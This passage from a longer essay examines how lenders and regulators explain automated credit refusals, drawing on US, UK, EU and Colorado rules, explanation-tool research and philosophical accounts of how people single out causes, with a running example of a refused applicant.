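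In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the research organisation FinRegLab, working with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, tested commercial and open-source tools of this kind on credit models of varying complexity. Among other things, the team examined whether the factors a tool named for a refused applicant mattered to the model's prediction about that person. Some tools could identify such factors reliably, even for complex models, but no tool was best at everything, and the results depended on how people chose and used the tools.

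This is fairly good news for supporters of regulation, because lenders with complex models can't credibly claim that finding principal reasons is impossible. But a tool can accurately identify factors that mattered without settling which of them belong in the letter's four places. The regulator would therefore have to check the lender's choice of tool and reference as well as the letter.

The law firm Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month* reports that CFPB examiners found car lenders using models with more than a thousand inputs, and that some of these lenders had not tested whether their process for selecting reasons gave accurate results. Their customers could not have discovered this from a letter with three or four plausible reasons, but the examiners had access to the process behind it.

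### Reasons that applicants cannot use

A reason can pass all these tests and still be useless as advice. Many companies choose the reasons for their notices by attribution, listing the features with the highest scores. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2025), Seung Hyun Cheon, Anneke Wernerfelt, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues applied such methods to lending data and found that the methods could produce "reasons without recourse", meaning features that people could not change, or could change without getting a different decision.

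They propose a different measure, the responsiveness score, which is the probability that a person would get the result they want by changing one feature, given the changes possible for them. Suppose each recent application lowers Ana's score by 15 points. With two applications instead of three she would have 575 points, with one she would have 590, and with none she would have 605. Only the last of these changes gets her the loan. If all three are equally likely, recent applications have a responsiveness score of 1/3. The length of her credit history has a score of 0 if all she can do is wait.

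The ranking of Ana's reasons therefore affects what she can do. If the lender compares her with people who just passed, the top reason is one she can act on. A comparison with all applicants puts her credit history first, which she can't change, and leaves out her recent applications if the lender gives only two reasons. Cheon and colleagues also show that some people have no feature they can change to get a different decision. They still get a list of reasons and may spend months trying to improve their chances, though it would be kinder to tell them that nothing would help for now.

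This is strong evidence against relying on principal reasons as advice, but weaker evidence against requiring them, because the requirement is also meant to expose discrimination. A lender could serve both aims by reporting the factors that counted and marking any that the applicant could realistically change.

There is little direct evidence on how much these notices help recipients. The closest field experiment concerns credit scores. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) studied more than 400,000 people with student loans, some of whom got emails saying they could look up their score. Those who got the emails became less likely to fall behind on their payments and, in a survey, were less likely to overestimate their scores. Some borrowers therefore seem to act on information about their credit. But the participants had not just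 been turned down for a loan, and learning one's score is different from learning three factors behind a refusal.

The Senate committee also hoped that lenders would discriminate less if they had to give reasons, which is harder to test. Researchers can count the refusals that lenders issued, but not the ones they avoided because they would have had to explain them. This effect would not depend on applicants reading or understanding their letters, so poor comprehension is a weaker objection to the notices than it first appears.

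### Guidance on complex models, and its withdrawal

For several years the CFPB read the duty to give reasons as a limit on which models lenders could use. In May 2022 it issued a circular barring lenders from using complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, stresses that the duty applied even if the lender could not work out why its model had refused someone. Such a lender would have had to find a better explanation method or another model.

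A second circular followed in September 2023. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders using the official sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons and a space for others, not to tick the nearest box when it wasn't the real reason. For example, if a program refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of the kind of shop they used, the lender would probably have to mention the type of shop, or whichever other details had mattered, rather than just "purchasing history".

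Checklists deserve this suspicion because their printed options may influence which reasons lenders give, as they seem to have done in the studies Hilton compared. But industry lawyers thought the CFPB was asking for too much. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) pointed out that the form itself uses broad phrases such as "unable to verify income". Lenders using newer kinds of data would have to be far more specific than those relying on ordinary credit reports.

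The lawyers were right about the inconsistency, but there is some justification for it, because applicants need more explanation of factors they wouldn't expect. Most people can guess what an unpaid debt has to do with credit, but few would guess that their choice of shop counted. The CFPB could also have removed the inconsistency by making the ordinary reasons more specific, for example by replacing "recent credit applications" with "three applications in the past six months", which is hardly longer.

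The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in *Withdrawn Guidance*. These include an opinion that existing borrowers had a right to reasons when a lender closed their account or worsened its terms, and a circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring.

The circulars had never been binding law, and Congress had not changed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so lenders still have to give specific principal reasons. Much of the 2023 circular, including the warning about ticking the nearest box, came from Regulation B and its commentary, so the withdrawal did not make that practice legal. Lenders lost the CFPB's worked examples and its explicit statement that they could not use models they were unable to explain. A court could still reach the same conclusion from the Act, which has no exception for complicated technology.

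The practical effect may be larger than the legal one. Ana can't see whether her lender tested its method for choosing reasons, so she depends on an agency to check. In its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024*, the CFPB said its fair lending work had since "shifted significantly" to fit the new administration's priorities. State officials, other federal agencies and applicants can still enforce the Act, but an applicant won't think of suing unless she has some reason to suspect that her letter is wrong.

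### Discrimination that a letter cannot show

In April 2026 the CFPB cut back parts of Regulation B but did not change the duty to give principal reasons. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule, which took effect on 21 July, removed liability for disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

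The loss of disparate impact still affects how much the notices can achieve. A lender causes a disparate impact when it applies the same policy to everyone, but the policy harms one group more than others without a good business reason. Suppose Ana's lender counted every car-loan quote as a separate application, and women who applied there typically collected more quotes than men. Thousands of women might then receive letters that accurately cited recent applications, and only a comparison of results for men and women would show the pattern.

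The Bloomberg Government article *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025) made a similar point about the proposal for the new rule. Lenders guard their algorithms as trade secrets, so statistics on outcomes may be the only way to detect some kinds of bias. If a law requires reasons but doesn't let anyone challenge unequal results, people have to detect bias from individual letters, which usually can't show it.

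The CFPB adopted the rule despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Courts may not accept its new reading of the Act. The National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs, including SolasAI, a company whose software tests models for discrimination, began one challenge with their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed another in a federal court in Massachusetts. That lawsuit challenges all three changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). A victory for the plaintiffs would restore a way of finding discriminatory patterns but would not change Ana's letter.

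Lenders are using more kinds of data. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). A proxy is a factor that stands in for another. If people of one race have shorter employment records because employers discriminated against them, a lender that scores length of employment can disadvantage them without knowing anyone's race. Its letter would truthfully give an ordinary-sounding principal reason, "length of employment".

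An applicant's rights can also depend on where such data came from. If a lender bought Ana's rent history from a company that sells consumer reports, it would have to name the company, and she could ask for the record and dispute mistakes in it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act would not give her those rights if the history came from the lender's own files, though the lender would still have to name rent history if it was a principal reason.

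### What a tighter rule could require

Lawmakers could fix most of the faults in Ana's notice. They could require lenders to compare applicants with people who narrowly passed, print the points lost for each reason, and state the current cut-off and any change in it over the past year. Ana's letter would then read roughly: "You scored 560 and needed 600. Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, you lost 30 points for three recent applications and 20 for debt. We raised the required score from 550 last month."

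The explanation is still very short, but Ana could use it to question how the lender counted her applications and to ask why it had raised the cut-off. If lawmakers worried that applicants would use the point values to manipulate their scores, they could let lenders round the numbers or omit them for the most easily manipulated factors.

A more serious difficulty is that lawmakers have to write one rule for many models. Comparing an applicant with people who narrowly passed makes sense when a lender makes a single decision with a single threshold. It is harder when a program sets an interest rate between 9% and 30%, because there is no threshold to pass. Lenders also still use methods that regulators wrote in 1982 for points tables, and a detailed rule for today's attribution tools might look just as dated in a few years.

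Lawmakers could reduce this problem by specifying what a method must achieve and having examiners test it. They could require, for example, that changing a stated reason moves the lender's own score substantially, and that no omitted factor moves it much more. A lender could then adopt better tools without waiting for a new regulation. But it would also be freer to choose a convenient method than under a fixed formula. This approach therefore needs an active regulator, and a regulator's priorities can change quickly, as the guidance withdrawn in 2025 shows.

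## The view that different people are owed different explanations

Adding the cut-off and the lost points would make the letter much more useful to Ana, but an examiner checking the lender would still learn very little from it. On the fifth view, no single letter can serve everyone who is owed an explanation, so decision-makers should have to give several. Regulators in Britain, Canada, the EU and Colorado have adopted some version of this.

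Four people might ask about Ana's refusal:

- Ana asks what she can dispute and what would get her the loan. She needs her score, the cut-off and the facts the lender counted, such as three recent applications.
- A loan officer reviewing her case asks whether to overrule the program. The officer needs to know how reliable scores around 560 are, and what the program can't take into account.
- An auditor asks whether the lender treats its applicants properly as a group. Ana's file is almost useless for this. The auditor needs the points table, its earlier versions and thousands of results.
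- A judge asks whether the lender broke the law in Ana's case. The judge needs the rules the lender was using that day, and evidence that the reasons in the letter were the real ones.

Their needs differ mainly because they have different powers. Ana can correct a mistake in her file, while an auditor may be able to get the points table changed. Defenders of this view can therefore offer a rule for choosing causes: tell people what they need to know to use their powers. This rule justifies short explanations better than everyday habit does, because it also limits what the decider can leave out. A lender may leave out the weights of a neural network, since Ana could do nothing with them, but it must tell her that it raised its cut-off, because she could complain about that or try a lender that hasn't raised its own.

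### Six types of explanation

The most detailed plan for tailoring explanations comes from the UK. In May 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute, published guidance on explaining AI decisions. Under the guidance, organisations should consider whether an explanation is for the affected person, the staff who have to pass it on, or an auditor.

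The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation and divides each into two parts. The process part shows that the organisation designed and ran its system responsibly. The outcome part deals with one particular decision. Ana's lender could cover everything in twelve short statements, such as these invented ones:

| Type | Process | Outcome for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale: the reasons for the decision | We use a points table so that our staff can explain every score. | You scored 560 and needed 600. Compared with people who narrowly passed, you lost 30 points for recent applications and 20 for debt. |
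| Responsibility: who runs the system and who can review a decision | Our credit committee sets the points and the cut-off. | The lending review team can look at your case again. |
| Data: which data the organisation used, and how | We set the points using past borrowers' repayment records. | We used your application form and a credit report listing three recent applications. |
| Fairness: how the organisation avoids bias | We compare approval rates for men and women every year. | A man with the same file would also have scored 560. |
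| Safety and performance: how accurate and reliable the system is | We check every three months how well scores predict missed payments. | The program was working normally when it scored you. |
| Impact: what the decision may do to the person and to society | We considered how refusals affect applicants before we introduced the table. | This refusal doesn't affect your current account. With no recent applications, you would have had 605 points. |

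The process column improves on American credit notices because it covers the lender's own choices, such as who set the cut-off. But none of the six types specifically requires the lender to mention that the cut-off went up last month. The change would fit under rationale or responsibility if the lender chose to include it.

Some of the other statements are true but not very informative. Ana's points table doesn't use sex, so a man with her file would get the same score even if the table put women at a disadvantage overall. The ICO also says that data, safety and impact explanations are meant partly to reassure people, and fairness explanations partly to build trust. A lender that mainly wanted fewer complaints would have a good reason to put these four types first.

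The ICO doesn't expect every affected person to get all six. Its advice is to give priority to rationale and responsibility in most cases, and to use the context to decide what else to include. The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022), which contains the full guidance, sets out five contextual factors:

- Domain is the setting in which the organisation makes the decision. People expect different things from a hospital and a court.
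- Impact is how much the decision can affect the person or society. The more serious the effects, the more the organisation should say about fairness and safety.
- Data means the kind of information the system uses. Social data such as Ana's debts can reflect bias, and people can sometimes change them, so rationale and fairness matter more. A brain scan raises more questions about accuracy.
- Urgency is how soon the person has to act on the decision. Someone who needs immediate treatment may want to hear about its consequences and the system's reliability before anything else.
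- Audience covers how much the recipients know and how vulnerable they are.

For Ana, these factors point to rationale and responsibility first, followed closely by data and fairness. This order is sensible, but another lender could apply the same factors and reach a different one.

The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* is not a statutory code, so a lender doesn't break the law just by ignoring it. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, allows organisations to make more decisions without human involvement, but they must tell people about significant decisions of this kind and let them comment, get a person to intervene and contest the result. The ICO then added a notice that its guidance was under review and might change. All the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. The guidance's six types of explanation are still useful as good practice, but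 organisations can't rely on it for an up-to-date account of the law.

### What the citizens' juries preferred

The ICO and the Turing Institute consulted industry and the public before writing the guidance. *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters* (Hubbard, 2019) presents the main themes of their interim report, and its title states the central one. They consulted the public through two citizens' juries, and Sabine van der Veer and colleagues published the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021).

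Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders should enter a rehabilitation programme instead of facing charges. For each use, they voted on three systems. The least accurate gave full explanations of its decisions, the most accurate gave none, and the third was in between on both accuracy and explanation.

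The jurors preferred accuracy to explanation in the two medical cases, but valued explanation at least as highly as accuracy in the other two. Those who favoured accuracy mentioned the effects of wrong decisions and the efficiency of services. Those who favoured explanation wanted people to be able to learn from a decision and improve their chances, and wanted humans to be able to find and correct bias.

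This is good evidence that people's wishes depend on the setting, although there were only 36 jurors. It is much weaker evidence for the six types, because the jurors chose between systems, not between explanations. None of the cases involved a loan. One might expect the jurors to have wanted explanations there too, because a refused borrower, like a refused job applicant, may be able to do better next time. But a lender with a points table couldn't use the result to argue for explaining less in exchange for accuracy, because it can explain its decisions without changing the model.

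### Principles and duties elsewhere

The main American attempt at general standards came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues proposed four principles in its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021):

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
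- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced its output or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The principles are voluntary, but they place a useful limit on tailoring. A lender can make its letter to Ana simpler than its report to an auditor, since "meaningful" depends on the reader, but both have to be accurate. The knowledge limits principle also covers whether the program could judge the case at all, which a list of reasons usually leaves out. If Ana had just moved from abroad and had no local credit record, the honest explanation might be that the program couldn't judge her, rather than that she looked risky.

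Canada varies the duty to explain with the stakes of the decision instead of the reader. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal departments. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system on one of four levels, from level I for decisions with brief, reversible effects to level IV for those with permanent ones. In the original version, a level I system needed only a general explanation of common results, which could be a list of questions and answers on a website. At level II, people refused a benefit or service could ask for an explanation of their own decision. At levels III and IV, the department had to send one with every refusal. Amendments in 2023 listed what an explanation must contain, including the system's role, the criteria it applied to the person's data and the principal factors behind the decision.

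Scaling duties to a decision's impact saves effort on trivial decisions. But the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, and the impact level describes typical effects. For example, a delay that most people barely notice might cause someone with no savings to lose their home.

The EU's AI Act gives separate rights to the organisation that uses a system and to the person it affects. Article 13 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, and any features that help explain its output. Article 86 lets someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on such a system ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the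 decision. Programs that assess people's creditworthiness or sift job applications generally count as high-risk.

Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for these uses. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so people may not be able to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

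Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive largely provides it for loans. Since 20 November 2026, a consumer whose creditworthiness a lender has assessed by automated processing can ask for a person to intervene. The lender must explain the logic, risks and effects of the processing, and the consumer can ask for a review. These rights are in addition to the explanation that the EU Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

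If Ana lived in the EU, the credit directive would therefore help her more than the AI Act, whose Article 86 would be more useful to a rejected job applicant. The directive also links the explanation to human review, so Ana could ask about the answer she got.

### Colorado's separate explanations

Colorado has written the idea of separate audiences into a single law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces an earlier AI law that never came into force. The new law covers programs that materially influence decisions on credit, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services, but exempts some organisations that other laws regulate.

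A company that develops such a program has to give each decider:

- a statement of its intended uses and known harmful ones;
- a description of the categories of training data, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations and risks;
- instructions for using and monitoring it, and for human review;
- whatever else the decider reasonably needs to explain decisions to people.

The developer must also report material updates. It can withhold trade secrets, but has to tell the decider that it has withheld something.

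The affected person gets much less. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the decider must describe the decision and the program's role in plain language, explain the person's rights, and say how to request more information. On request, it must name the program, its version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can correct wrong data, though not a score or a prediction, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

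The human reviewer must have enough information to understand the program's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The Act lists no such requirement for the notice to the affected person. So the loan officer reviewing Ana's case would have a clearer right to the reasons for her score than Ana would.

The state's attorney general had to fill in the details of the notice. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August 2026 draft by the Colorado Department of Law, requires deciders to give specific principal reasons. As in federal credit law, citing "internal standards or policies" is not enough. The required detail is still modest, since deciders can simply cite "credit score and length of employment".

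The draft requires more than the federal rules when a program draws conclusions about someone. If an employer rejected an applicant because a program had inferred their social class from their job history and address, the employer would have to state both the inference and the data behind it. An ordinary list of factors might mention only "employment history", which sounds harmless. If a score was among the reasons, whoever made the decision would have to disclose it too. Ana would learn that she scored 560, but the draft's rules on scores don't mention the cut-off.

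Business and consumer groups wanted opposite changes to the rules. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a revised draft still went beyond the Act in several places. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026. The August provisions on reasons indicate what the attorney general wanted, but deciders will have to follow the adopted wording, which may differ. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes several of the adopted provisions. If someone at the company sees a program's score before or while deciding, the rules presume that the score materially influenced the decision. The company can rebut this with evidence that the person looked at substantial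 other information and had the time, authority and expertise to disagree. The company has 15 days to answer a request for more information and 45 days to complete a human review, in which AI may not assist.

This gives companies a strong reason to explain scores properly to their own staff, because someone who doesn't understand a score can hardly show that they judged it independently. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules cover decisions about existing loans and debts as well as new loans.

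Ana might not get a second letter in Colorado. A lender that sends the federal credit notice also meets the state's notice requirements if that notice includes everything the state requires. If something was missing, she couldn't sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. According to Staney, enforcement is on hold until two weeks after a federal court rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

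California's rules, which take effect on the same day, entitle fewer people to a fuller explanation. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that Californians will be able to ask how a program processed their information, including the parameters and the output about them. But the rules apply only when a business uses the output without meaningful human involvement. If a recruiter properly reviews a program's ranking before rejecting an applicant, the applicant is not owed an explanation under California's rules, but may well be owed one in Colorado.

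### What explanation software can supply

These laws assume that someone can produce the explanations. Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya, Marco Huber and colleagues examined this assumption for European law in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024). They considered data protection, product safety and liability, and company managers' duty to check that advice is plausible before relying on it. For each area, they worked out which properties an explanation would need and compared them with what existing methods offered.

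They concluded that each area of law needs explanations with different properties, which supports the case for several explanations. A manager deciding whether to trust a recommendation needs to judge whether it makes sense, while someone injured by a product may have to show what went wrong in one case. They also found that the methods of the time did not fully meet any of these needs. The main gaps were in correctness, meaning whether an explanation reflects what the model did, and in estimates of how confident one can be in the explanation.

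Correctness matters to every audience, so tailoring an explanation can't make up for getting it wrong. A judge who gets a detailed but wrong explanation may be worse off than Ana with a vague one, because the detail makes it more convincing. Wrong explanations are less of a problem for Ana's points table, and FinRegLab's results suggest that good tools can limit the problem in complex credit models.

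*The explanation dialogues* (2025) describes a study in which legal experts evaluated explanations from such software, using a questionnaire, interviews and a credit case. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They were probably a demanding audience, but their reaction is still awkward for lenders that send similar output to ordinary customers. Someone still has to decide what an applicant needs and rework the output into something the applicant can use.

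### Who decides what each person needs

In most of these schemes, the decider chooses which explanation each audience gets. Under the British guidance, Ana's lender picks the types of explanation that seem suitable for its audience. It may sincerely conclude that applicants want practical advice and don't care how it sets its cut-off, but this conclusion also saves it the most trouble. The critics' complaint about choosing reasons therefore applies to choosing audiences too, since a lender that would rather not disclose something can give the more respectable excuse that its customers prefer simple explanations.

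Tailoring also tends to give the least information to the people with the least power. Under the AI Act, the bank learns about a program's accuracy and limitations from its supplier, while the applicant can ask for the main elements of one decision. Colorado divides information in a similar way. This is reasonable in that the bank has to run the program and Ana doesn't. But if people get only what they need to use their existing powers, those with few powers will get short explanations and may never find the evidence they would need to demand more. *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on Colorado's rules, similarly argues that an invitation to appeal is of little use unless people can identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it.

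Different explanations of the same decision can also contradict each other, or appear to. Suppose the lender tells Ana that her recent applications counted most against her, and tells an auditor that her credit history did. Both statements could be true if the letter and the report used different comparison groups. But the lender could also be telling each of them whatever serves its own interests.

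Deciders can meet much of this criticism by basing every explanation on one record and letting people ask for more of it. For Ana's loan, this could work as follows:

1. When the lender makes its decision, it saves her data, her points, the cut-off, the version of the points table and any notes by staff.
2. It draws every explanation from this record, and adds a copy of each one to the file, along with the comparison group it used.
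3. Ana gets a short letter. She can then ask for her full points and the facts behind them, and after that for the recent history of the cut-off.
4. A reviewer, auditor or judge can see more of the record than Ana, including everything the lender has told her.

The lender would no longer decide alone what Ana needs, because she could keep asking. Its explanations could still differ in length and emphasis, but an auditor could quickly check whether they were consistent. The cost should be modest, since Colorado already requires developers and deciders to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show that they have complied, and these may include version numbers and change logs. Ana would lose some privacy because the lender would keep her data for longer, and it would still need a fair way to protect trade secrets.

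Layers work less well for people who don't know what to ask. Ana has no reason to request the history of the cut-off if she assumes it has always been 600. The law would therefore need to require lenders to include, in the first letter, facts that applicants are unlikely to suspect.

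## Is the line between a cause and a background condition factual or moral?

If a law made lenders disclose facts that applicants are unlikely to suspect, Ana's lender would have to tell her that the cut-off had risen from 550 to 600. The lender might object that her applications and her debt caused the refusal, and that the cut-off was only a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire. If the line between causes and background conditions is factual, the lender may be right, and its letter omits nothing that belongs in it. But if the line depends on who ought to have acted differently, the lender has judged Ana's conduct and presented that judgment as a finding about her file.

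### All the conditions, or one of them

John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that there is no factual line between a cause and a background condition. If a man eats a certain dish and dies, people say the dish killed him, though it would not have done so without his particular constitution and state of health. Most effects follow only from several conditions together, and Mill held that the real cause is all of them. Philosophically speaking, he wrote, we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them" and withhold it from the others. He thought people were capricious in choosing which condition to call the cause.

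Lewis likewise wanted his theory of causation to cover all causes equally, and he offered no account of the "principles of invidious discrimination" by which people single one out. *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* reports that most philosophers have followed Mill in thinking that the choice can only be pragmatic. Its author, Franklin-Hall, looks for a firmer basis in a trade-off between abstraction and stability, or roughly between leaving out detail and citing a relationship that holds in varied circumstances.

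Mill's position counts against the lender, because the cut-off is as much a part of the real cause as Ana's applications are. It doesn't help Ana much either, because she can't call the cut-off *the* cause, and Mill's whole set of conditions gives no basis for choosing the two or three that should go in a letter.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie offered a more exact test in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). Suppose experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit alone wouldn't have burned the house down, since there also had to be something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. Together these conditions were enough, but the others would not have been enough without the short circuit. Houses can also burn down without short circuits. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary*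 but *sufficient* for the result.

Ana's 55 points for recent applications pass this test. Her other four scores add up to 505, so the maximum for applications would have given her 605 points and the loan. The maximum for her payment record, credit history or debt alone would also have taken her past 600. Her income fails the test because she already has the maximum there, so the other facts guarantee her refusal whatever she earns. The cut-off passes, since a total of 560 leads to a refusal only if the lender requires more than 560. Mackie's test is purely factual and rules out income, but it leaves five candidates, including the lender's own policy, and doesn't rank them.

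To explain why people still single out one condition, Mackie introduced the causal field, the background that someone asking a causal question takes for granted. Anything the same throughout the field can't be the answer. When someone asks what caused a man's skin cancer, they may want to know why he developed it now and not earlier. The field is then his own life, and the answer might be that he was exposed to radiation. But if they want to know why he got cancer when other men exposed to radiation did not, the radiation is part of the field and the answer must be something else about him.

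If the field is everyone who applied to Ana's lender this month, the cut-off is a background condition because it is the same for all of them. Her points become the background condition if the field is her own file over the past two months, when only the cut-off changed. What varies within a field is a matter of fact once somebody has chosen the field, but nothing about the refusal determines which field is right.

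### Control, abnormality and deliberate acts

In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), R. G. Collingwood described a practical sense of "cause", in which a cause is something we can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent its effect. In his example, a car skids on a corner and overturns, and each person involved identifies the cause as the condition he can control. For the driver, the cause is that he took the corner too fast. For the county surveyor it is a fault in the road, and for the manufacturer it is a fault in the car's design.

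Collingwood's account is a fairly good defence of a letter about Ana's applications and debt, because she can change those but not the cut-off. On the same account, though, the cut-off is a cause for the lender, whose credit committee can change it. If explanations go only to applicants and cover only what applicants can change, the lender may never fix a bad cut-off.

Lawyers have to decide which conditions count as causes before they can decide who pays. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that judges and ordinary people use much the same principles to do this, and that abnormal conditions, which Hilton and Slugoski later tested, are one of two kinds of factor that stand out as causes. What is abnormal depends on who is asking. In *Culpable Causation*, Alicke (1992) retells their example of a man with stomach ulcers who gets indigestion after eating parsnips.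 His wife blames the parsnips because he has ulcers every day. His doctor is more likely to cite the ulcers because most people can eat parsnips. Customs and duties also affect what counts as normal. If a gardener fails to water the flowers and they die, people call that failure the cause, even though the neighbours didn't water them either.

The other kind of factor is a voluntary human act. Suppose A drops a lit cigarette in some bracken, and the flames are about to go out when B deliberately pours petrol on them. B caused the forest fire, although the fire would not have happened without A's act. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames instead, A would have caused it. Hart and Honoré used such principles to argue against lawyers who thought that, once it is clear the harm would not have happened without the defendant, any further question about causes is really a question of policy.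 They believed courts could often find a cause before deciding whom to hold liable.

Their principles don't clearly favour Ana's lender. Three recent applications may be abnormal among the lender's customers, but a cut-off of 600 is abnormal in the lender's recent history. Raising the cut-off also looks more like B's voluntary act than Ana's applications do, because whoever raised it must have known that the lender would now refuse people with 550 to 599 points. Ana applied voluntarily too, but to find a car loan.

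The neurophysiologist Germund Hesslow surveyed proposals of this kind in *The Problem of Causal Selection* (1988). Philosophers had suggested that people select conditions that are unexpected or abnormal, that can be used to control the outcome, or for which somebody is responsible, among several others. Applied to Ana's refusal, such criteria give different results:

| What the explainer looks for | What it selects |
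|---|---|
| Something unusual among this month's applicants | Three recent applications |
| Something unusual for this lender | A cut-off of 600 |
| Something Ana can change | Her applications and, more slowly, her debt |
| Something the lender can change | The cut-off or the points table |
| A decision that somebody knew would lead to refusals | Raising the cut-off |
| A broken rule | Nothing |

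Hesslow concluded that the condition people select as the cause mostly depends on what they compare the case with. An unusual condition, for example, sets the case apart from the usual ones. If he is right, Mill was wrong to call the choice capricious, because someone who knows the comparison can often predict which condition a person will pick. But the dispute then shifts to how people choose the comparison, which can still depend on a judgement about how things ought to be.

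The table also raises a problem for the view that the line is strictly moral. Neither Ana nor the lender broke a rule, so if people called only wrongdoing a cause, the decision to refuse her would have no cause.

### Pens, a car crash and two wires

Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether rules affect people's judgements about causes. In the best-known experiment, by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008), a receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them but professors are not, though both do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Each participant rated one statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.2 for the statement that Professor Smith caused the problem and 2.8 for the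 same statement about the assistant, even though the problem depended equally on both.

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, review two follow-up studies that make it unlikely that participants named the professor just because they found it more unusual for a professor to take a pen. When the story allowed professors to take pens as well, participants were less inclined to say that Smith had caused the problem. In another version, professors were still forbidden to take pens but always did, while assistants never did. Participants still tended to name the professor. The rule therefore had its own effect, which in this case outweighed the effect of how often each group took pens.

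Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, explain the result by what people imagine when something goes wrong. People readily imagine a normal event in place of an abnormal one, and if that would have prevented the problem, they call the abnormal event its cause. They seldom imagine the reverse, so they rarely consider that the assistant might have left the pens alone.

To find out whether participants were just assigning blame, Hitchcock and Knobe wrote stories in which there was nothing to blame anyone for. Their 3,422 participants included 327 who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in the subject. In one story, a patient can get a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The pharmacist signs as usual, the doctor signs in defiance of a hospital policy against the drug, and the patient recovers. Participants gave an average rating of 3.9 out of 7 to the statement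 that the doctor's decision caused the recovery, and 2.5 to the same statement about the pharmacist's decision. In another story, a machine short-circuits because two wires touch the battery at once, though only the black wire is supposed to touch it. The red wire averaged 4.9 and the black one 2.7. The trained philosophers showed the same pattern.

"Moral" is too narrow a word for the standards people use to pick out causes, because nobody thinks a wire has behaved immorally. Hitchcock and Knobe also imagine a company with rich, corrupt owners that makes dolls few families can afford. An employee who ignores the company's rules may do nothing morally wrong, yet the rules still define how the factory is supposed to run, and people can use them to pick out a cause. People could likewise treat a lender's cut-off as simply how lending works there, without judging whether it is fair.

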